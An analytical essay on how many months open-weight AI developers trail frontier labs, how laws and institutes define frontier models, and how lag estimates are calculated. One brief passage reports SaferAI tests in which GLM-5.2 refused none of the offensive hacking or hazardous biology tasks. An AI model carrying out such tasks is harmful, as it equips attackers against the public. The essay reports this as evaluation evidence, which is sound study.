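One likely reason is that Chinese developers have fewer chips, partly because of American export controls. Amodei had expected the difference in chips to "grow greatly" with the next generation of computing clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the main models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z AI in 2025 each took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, more than ten times as much, but marks that figure as speculative.

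More compute doesn't guarantee a proportionate lead, because a developer with poor methods can waste most of its advantage in chips. xAI's Grok 4 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out within about two weeks of each other in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 100 times as much training compute, yet it scored only 2 points higher. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

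The leaders' spending has grown greatly since Amodei's essay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. That is more than five times what SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had spent on servers by early 2025, although much of Anthropic's money goes to running models for customers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company has committed to spending at least $417 billion more on chips and servers, which few followers can match even if they match the leaders' methods.

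### Models the leaders hold back

The comparisons so far cover only released models. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the public had no model of that class until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released.

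Measured from the end of training, a follower's lag equals the gap between release dates, plus the time the leader waited before release, minus the time the follower waited. If Anthropic waited the full 114 days that Cloutier and colleagues allow for Fable 5, Kimi K3 was 151 days (about five months) behind it instead of 37, provided Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as soon as training ended. If Moonshot took a month to test it, the lag falls to about four months. Outsiders know neither delay exactly, and the true lag could be well below five months or somewhat above 37 days.

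Anthropic's more recent models give a rough idea of the hidden lead's size. thezvi's review of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 describes two stronger models that the public can't use. One was an early version of Mythos 5.2, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found better at AI research than the released version. The other was an internal model from the next generation. thezvi considers the generations reasonably close in capability, which suggests a hidden lead of one step. If a step takes about 51 days, the recent average between releases, the lead is about 2 points on the ECI.

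That is only a guess, for several reasons. A laboratory may keep a model internal for longer than one release cycle. It may also hold back a model that is exceptional in one subject and ordinary in others, and papers in mathematics are weak evidence of how well the model that wrote them writes software. Followers have unreleased models as well. Some delays also reduce the lead, because they postpone a model's training rather than its release. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market flotation discloses that the company put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

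An internal model could still matter more than its score suggests if its developer uses it to build the next one. Amodei wrote in his essay that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make better ones. According to thezvi, METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A lag that has been constant for years could start to grow if the leaders get such a boost from models that followers lack, though it may not if followers get a similar boost a few months later.

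### What buyers pay for

Revenue is a different kind of evidence, because customers have more reason to care about real performance than about benchmarks. Vercel runs a gateway that programmers use to send requests to many developers' models. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026), Anthropic received 65.1% of spending on the gateway in July 2026 for 30% of the tokens. On those figures, its customers paid about 4.4 times as much per token as other developers' customers did.

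A month later, open-weight models overtook closed ones in tokens processed. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that they processed 56% of tokens in August, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of the spending. Anthropic alone received 64%. A token from an open-weight model cost roughly an eighth as much as one from a closed model, so the followers earned little from their large share of usage.

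The gateway's users are programmers who can easily switch models. Businesses in general have moved less. Ramp, a company that handles card payments and invoices for American firms, can see which AI suppliers its customers pay:

| Measure | Share of firms | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses paying Anthropic | 43.5% | July |
| US businesses paying OpenAI | 39.7% | July |
| US businesses paying xAI | 4% | July |
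| AI-using businesses paying a platform that offers open-weight models | 6.1% | July |

The first three shares and the last come from Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. The lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4% of the firms using those platforms in June also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They were heavy users of AI, with median monthly spending of $248 per employee, compared with about $11 for all firms that buy it. For now, these firms are adding cheap models to expensive ones. Payment data don't include firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, so actual use of these models is probably higher.

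Anthropic's accounts show how large the reward for leading can be. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, but quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%. thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models were less clearly the best, though seasonal demand may have played a part.

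Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. Followers are four to seven months behind, so Anthropic earned most of its money before they could sell an equivalent. However, new models are not always the most capable, and some customers choose them because they cost less. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) found that most tokens on Vercel's gateway go to models available for less than four months, and that by then most tokens were going to cheap open-weight models.

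### When an older level is good enough

The best argument against this view is that many buyers don't need the best model. Fable 5 was the most capable and most expensive model on the market in July 2026. A month after its launch, it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Ramp Economics Lab concluded that "more performance is not worth the price tag." On Vercel's gateway, nine out of ten teams that had been using Fable 5 reduced their use of it in August.

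More of those teams switched to Anthropic's own Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any follower's model or any other alternative. Buyers also sometimes pay extra. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days of arriving on the gateway it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models.

Whether a lead is worth paying for depends on the difficulty of the work, because the same score gap can matter far more on harder tasks. On the ECI's S-shaped curve, with a slope of 0.2, a leader scoring 165 succeeds on 99.8% of tasks with a difficulty of 135, and a follower 7.5 points behind succeeds on 98.9%, so most customers would choose the cheaper model. On tasks with a difficulty of 165, the leader succeeds 50% of the time and the follower only 18%.

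As followers improve, they can easily do more of today's work. Anthropic warns investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow, and it cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. It can keep charging a premium only if customers continue to find harder tasks worth doing. So far they have, and The Indian Express reports that its existing customers spent about nine times as much in the year to September 2026 as they had a year earlier.

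There are also uses for which no fixed level of capability is enough, because the user is competing with someone else's model. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can stop upgrading once errors are rare, but one defending its network against an attacker with a frontier model has to keep upgrading, because the attacker's model will be better in six months.

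## How laws, institutes and developers define a frontier model

Governments, institutes and companies define a frontier model in four main ways: by how it compares with the best existing models, by the amount of computation used to train it, by whether it has dangerous capabilities, and by the size of the company that built it. A developer's legal duties can depend on which definition applies.

### Comparison with the best existing models

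Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. They defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition covers only models more capable than any existing one, so it excludes later models that only match the most advanced, as well as the models the four founders were selling at the time.

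The British government chose a broader definition for its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. It described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models." A model can therefore qualify by matching today's most advanced models, without exceeding them. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration extended the term to some narrow systems that could cause harm.

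Sixteen companies adopted nearly the same definition in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but the commitments have no legal force. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that one of the sixteen, Zhipu AI (now called Z AI), had published no safety framework for its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Whether that broke the promise depends partly on the definition, since Z AI could argue that a model a few months behind the leading models doesn't match them.

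The UK's AI Security Institute still uses the term loosely. The tests for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* focused on language models from 2022 to October 2025 that "represent the frontier of AI capability" and were likely to be used in high-stakes settings. The institute set no minimum score, and it tested open-source models separately to track how capabilities spread. A loose definition is enough for an institute that only has to decide what to test next, but a company facing a fine would want a more definite one.

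The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Its provider must then test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, and can be fined for failing to do so. The Act doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced or how close to them another model must come.

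The best argument for comparative definitions is that they keep up with progress without being amended. New capabilities usually appear first in the strongest models, so testing those models is likely to reveal the most. But a developer can't know before release whether its model will match rivals' unreleased ones. Comparative definitions are also less useful for identifying dangerous models than for choosing which models to test for new capabilities, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid in June could still do so in December, even if five better models have come out since.

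Epoch AI's database instead classes a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when its developer released it. A model keeps this status permanently. The rule needs no benchmark results, so researchers can apply it to models older than today's tests. It works well for measuring how fast the largest training runs are growing. It is less useful for judging who has caught up, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others, so a mediocre model can make the list and a good one can miss it.

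### Training compute as a legal line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first well-known compute threshold for these models. Its legal term was "dual-use foundation model" rather than "frontier model", and it defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to do so. It provisionally required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

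California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The total number of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving much of its training to a later stage.

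The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Any model above California's threshold is a frontier model, but under the EU's rules, a provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which writes briefings for compliance teams, most capable commercial language models exceed it.

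The EU and California may also count training computation differently when one model has helped to train another. A recital of the EU Act, which guides its interpretation, includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but the Californian definition doesn't mention it. A developer that trained on the outputs of a leading developer's model could therefore have a strong model with a low official computation total, at least in California.

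France and Germany have pressed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who often warns about AI's dangers, also supported revising it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the Act's other criteria for systemic risk, which makes classification depend more on compute.

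By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the existing one outdated and expected tens of models to exceed it within months. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. It kept the duties for the largest general-purpose models on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine the providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a guide from 20 November, describes the main changes to the Act without mentioning a new threshold, so the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold still appears to apply.

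### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a company has booked 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. After 90 days it will have used about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. It will pass the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ after about 145 days. The company can therefore hire lawyers and safety testers before the model exists, and its cloud provider can check whether the total is plausible.

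Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the decision is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria suggest why legislators value compute thresholds, since a capability test does badly on all three. The department must also aim for a definition that picks out models actually at the frontier, which compute thresholds do less well than they meet the other criteria.

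In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, is easy to quantify, and is known early. But they wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine what precautions the developer should take. They called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, expected thresholds to need updating, and recommended adding other measures over time.

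Some errors are tolerable in a threshold used as a filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because the model might be released without anyone outside the company examining it. Much of the argument is therefore about how often a dangerous model will fall below the threshold.

### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that it would happen often. She called the thresholds governments had adopted "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed number. Better data, distillation and extra computation while answering all improve a model without adding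 much to its training compute. No one can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, either.

One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which she said far outperformed the older Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with more than 22 times as many parameters. Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in training compute, since Meta trained its smaller model on far more text. Estimated as six times parameters times tokens, training compute was about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, a ratio of about five. The example still supports her argument, because Llama performed better with about a fifth of the compute.

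Her criticism applies especially to developers that follow a leader. Suppose a leader trains a dangerous model with 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to cross California's threshold, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of three each year. A follower six months later needs only about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and one two years later needs 1.1 × 10²⁵. The law covers the leader's model but not the followers' equally capable ones. Meanwhile, if developers keep making their training runs larger, the fixed threshold catches more and more models that are far below the frontier.

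Heim and Koessler could answer that regulators should keep adjusting the threshold, but there are reasons to move it either way. Raising it would exempt ordinary models, as France and Germany want, while lowering it would keep models with older dangerous capabilities covered as those capabilities take less compute to reproduce. Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust to the models developers have recently released, together with an index combining several measures of risk. An adjustable threshold would work somewhat like Epoch AI's top ten. It would track the frontier better than a fixed one but still wouldn't cover a developer that reproduces an older dangerous capability later.

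Her objections are strongest against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger. They are weaker against a law that uses compute only as a filter, because she doesn't offer another measure that developers can calculate as easily before training. Lawmakers who want both early warning and good coverage probably need a compute threshold and a way to designate models that fall below it, which the EU has and SB 53 doesn't.

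### Dangerous capability

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including Hooker, instead defined "frontier AI" as "highly capable foundation models" that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Such capabilities include helping to design a biological weapon and evading human control. They argued that these models need special regulation because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and because it is hard to stop people misusing a model after release or to stop the capabilities spreading to other developers.

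This definition targets the harm that regulators fear, so a follower's model counts as frontier AI if it could be dangerous enough, even when better models exist. The word "could" is there because nobody can be sure what a new model will do until people have tested it, and perhaps not then. This uncertainty also makes the definition hard to apply before a model is trained, since neither the developer nor the regulator can show whether it will be harmful. The paper considered training compute as a practical stand-in for how dangerous a model could be.

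Several leading developers make finer distinctions in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important vulnerabilities by itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Google DeepMind's framework similarly lists "critical capability levels" at which, without precautions, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

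These thresholds don't depend on how a model ranks against others, but they are hard to measure. Under the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons of mass destruction. When the company released Claude Opus 4 that month, it couldn't establish whether the model had crossed this threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could have concluded from the same evidence that the model had not crossed it. Developers can also rewrite their own frameworks, and followers without a framework face no such threshold.

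A slightly less capable model may be the greater risk if it does whatever a user asks. The Next Web quoted Henry Papadatos of SaferAI as saying, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete the benchmark.

### The White House's secret threshold

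The US government adopted a capability definition in June 2026. President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified method of testing models' cyber capabilities. The method would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order responds to the concern that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them with little human help, as the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. Participation is voluntary. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reported.

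In August officials showed companies the resulting framework. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing people briefed on it, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. This definition considers both how a model compares with others and how dangerous it is, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would review a covered model for 30 days before release, and during that time the company would restrict its own employees' access.

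The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told industry they were considering extending the framework to open weights, but no extension appears to have followed by December 2026. Outsiders can't check the text because the government hasn't published it, and it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

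A voluntary scheme would have had little influence on the main open-weight followers anyway, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which matters less to Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, told Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exemption of American open-weight models is harder to justify on security grounds, since a government review before release is most useful when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

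The government has a good reason for secrecy, since attackers could learn from published tests what it worries about, and developers could train their models to pass them. But secrecy also leaves smaller American developers unable to tell whether they are covered. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the strongest models. A follower might not learn that it had reached the official frontier until it asked the government to test its model.

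### The size of the developer

Three American states combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. In California, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information with each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally.

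The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered cheaper models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions.

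Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit each year. This is the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Status in early December 2026 |
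|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
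| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

The dates for New York come from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and those for Illinois come from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Congress could still override state laws. Pillsbury reported that a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

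New York's original cost test would have excluded equally capable models as computing prices fell. It valued computing at average American cloud prices when training began. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, so a model at the compute threshold would have met the cost test too. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost about $69 million and the model would no longer count as a frontier model. A revenue threshold doesn't depend on computing prices, and accountants already audit revenue.

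Dropping the distillation clause was a bigger loss for anyone concerned about followers, because no other part of these state laws was written for developers that reach a high level cheaply by learning from someone else's model. Under the amended act, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The dropped clause would have been difficult to enforce, since the state would have had to prove which model a developer had learned from and that this earlier model was a frontier model under the act.

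In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest applying rules to developers that spend very large sums on AI research and development, rather than to models that cross a technical threshold. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its projects. It may guard its weights poorly, use an unreleased model carefully or ignore warnings from staff, and none of this depends on the compute used for a particular product. Companies also change more slowly than training methods, so the rules would need less updating. Small firms and universities would fall below the spending threshold and could experiment without hiring compliance staff.

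The states, however, based their test on revenue rather than spending. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold little can therefore train a leading model and avoid the fuller duties until the year after its sales pass $500 million, while a technology conglomerate with one model just over the compute line has those duties from the start. California's legislators originally set the figure at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The $500 million figure is therefore more a political compromise than a judgement about where risk begins.

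The White House has since gone further and named the companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a one-page accord on what its subtitle calls "Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) observed that the commitments don't appear to extend to the rest of the industry. No law enforces them. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the six agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year. A list makes clear which companies are covered, but a follower is added only if it is invited and agrees to join.

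Any test based on size may one day miss a dangerous model built by a small company. In their findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but warned that models from such companies might later pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

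## How a lag in months is calculated

A lag is the time between two dates. The later date is usually easy to find because it is the day the follower released its model. The earlier date depends on which of the leaders' models the follower is judged to have matched, and analysts choose that model in different ways. They also disagree about whether a near miss counts as a match, and whether to measure the lag on release day or on every day afterwards. Two calculations that used the same scores and dates put Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 five months behind in one case and more than eight in the other.

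### Epoch AI's daily comparison

For Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated a separate lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those released by then. They then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model. The day's lag was the number of days since that date, and they averaged the daily lags.

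To decide what counted as "significantly better", they allowed for uncertainty in the scores by redrawing the benchmark results at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitting the whole index. Repeating this produced many slightly different versions of every score. They compared the two models within each version, because a redraw that raises one model's score may raise the other's too. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the versions, they treated it as having caught up, even if it scored lower in all the others.

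Under this rule, the average lag was four months. Requiring the open model's own score to be strictly higher than the leader's raised the average to six months. The score gap, which requires no matching, averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The lenient rule favours models with few test results, because their scores are less certain and a tie is harder to rule out. Under the strict rule, noise in the scores can change the lag by months. In the May edition of the index, Z AI's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so its strict lag ran from GPT-5's release to its own on 7 April 2026, a total of 243 days. By June, a revision well within the margin of error had raised its score to 150.7, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so the count started from Gemini 3 Pro's release instead and the lag fell to 140 days.

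Emberson's earlier study for Epoch AI, published in October 2025, covered January 2023 onward. It found an average lag of 3.5 months, which the summary gives as three, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Ties counted as matches here too, but Emberson averaged over levels of capability instead of days. For each ECI score that open-weight models had reached, he measured how long after the frontier they reached it. The later figure of four months is well inside the earlier interval and comes from a different kind of average, so the two studies are weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

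### Kimi K2.6 worked through

Epoch AI's May table has everything needed to calculate a lag for Kimi K2.6 by hand, except the results of the significance tests. These are the main leading models around its release:

| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
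| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

The simplest calculation counts from the first crossing, the earliest date on which any model scored at least as high as the follower. Gemini 3 Pro was the first to pass Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60, on 18 November. That was 153 days, or about five months, before 20 April. Epoch AI's strict rule gives almost the same lag for 20 April, because the leader last scored lower than Kimi K2.6 on 17 November.

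Allowing ties can shorten the lag a great deal. Suppose that, under the significance test, Kimi K2.6 tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, which was 2.6 points ahead, but not with GPT-5.3 Codex, which was 4.3 points ahead. GPT-5.2 Pro led until 4 February, so the lag would be only 75 days. It would be shorter because the count would start from a stronger model, and from that model's last day in the lead instead of its first.

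The score gap can also be converted into months by dividing it by the rate at which the frontier rises. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.75 points above Kimi K2.6, which is about six months of progress if the frontier rises 15 points a year. This method works only if a point means the same all the way up the scale, as Epoch AI intends. The result also depends heavily on the rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the frontier's growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that rate, the same gap would equal nearly 12 months.

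A lag based on the score gap is sensitive to the leaders' latest releases. On 20 April, the best model was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead, which converts to a lag of about five months. The release of GPT-5.5 Pro three days later raised that lag to six months. The lag measured by first crossing grew by three days over the same period.

A score gap can also be expressed as a difference in the length of tasks models can handle. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon, as METR measures it. If that relationship still held in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro could handle tasks nearly three times as long as Kimi K2.6 could.

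### Looking back and looking forward

The first-crossing calculation starts at the follower's release and counts back to the first model at the same level. An analyst can also start with one of the leader's models and count forward to the first follower to match it. In Epoch AI's May table, Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, 256 days (8.4 months) after GPT-5's release. Counting back from Kimi K2.6 gave a lag of five months.

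The two answers differ because scores rise in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-5, and the leaders had reached that higher score only in November. Only the backward lag gives the follower credit for those extra points. If the leader's model set a record when it came out, the forward lag to the first model that matches it is always at least as long as the backward lag from that matching model.

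Someone preparing for the spread of a dangerous capability needs the forward figure, because their time to prepare starts when the capability first appears. A customer choosing between two products may care more about the backward figure, which shows how long ago the leaders offered what the follower offers now.

Unlike backward lags, forward lags can't be calculated for the leaders' newest models, because nobody has matched them yet. Leaving these models out makes followers look faster than they are, because levels that take a long time to match are the most likely to be missing. Suppose a leader released one model on 1 January and a better one on 1 July, and a follower matched the first after four months but hadn't matched the second by 31 December. Counting only the completed match gives an average lag of four months. But the second model has already gone six months without a match, so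 the true average must be at least five months, and it will be seven if the second match takes ten months.

Emberson's October 2025 average probably had this bias, because it left out levels that open-weight models hadn't yet reached. The best open-weight model with a score at the time was the May version of DeepSeek's R1, at 139.6, while the frontier was at 150. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 144.2, probably too far above R1 to count as a tie. By the scores in the May 2026 table, no open-weight model passed o3 until Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, 286 days (more than nine months) after o3's release. Epoch AI also pointed to an error in the other direction. The gap at the end of the study probably looked wider than it was, because newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 didn't yet have enough test results for a score.

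The standard statistical remedy is to keep each unfinished case in the calculation and count it as having lasted at least as long as it has so far. Medical researchers do this when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. None of the published estimates described here use this method. Most look back instead, including the one in *How far behind are open models*, a study of 17 benchmarks.

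### Raschka's study

Raschka published his figures for open-weight releases since May 2024 on 3 December 2026. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations, so it works on the same principle as the ECI.

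For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. He did not treat scores within the margin of error as ties. Readers can usually identify the closed model by counting back the number of days he reports from the open-weight model's release.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | First closed model at that level |
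|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o, judging by the date |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview or o1-mini, judging by the date |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | 95 days | A model from spring 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

He concludes that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. The lags follow no steady trend, since Llama in 2024 had almost the same lag as Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026.

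Raschka gives two lags for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days and 93 days, both counted from Claude Fable 5.1's release on 1 September. The second is longer because another 29 days had passed by 3 December without a better open-weight model. Ergo's lag grew from 175 days to 177 for the same reason. Subtracting 93 from 177 puts the best Chinese and American open-weight models 84 days apart, or about three months.

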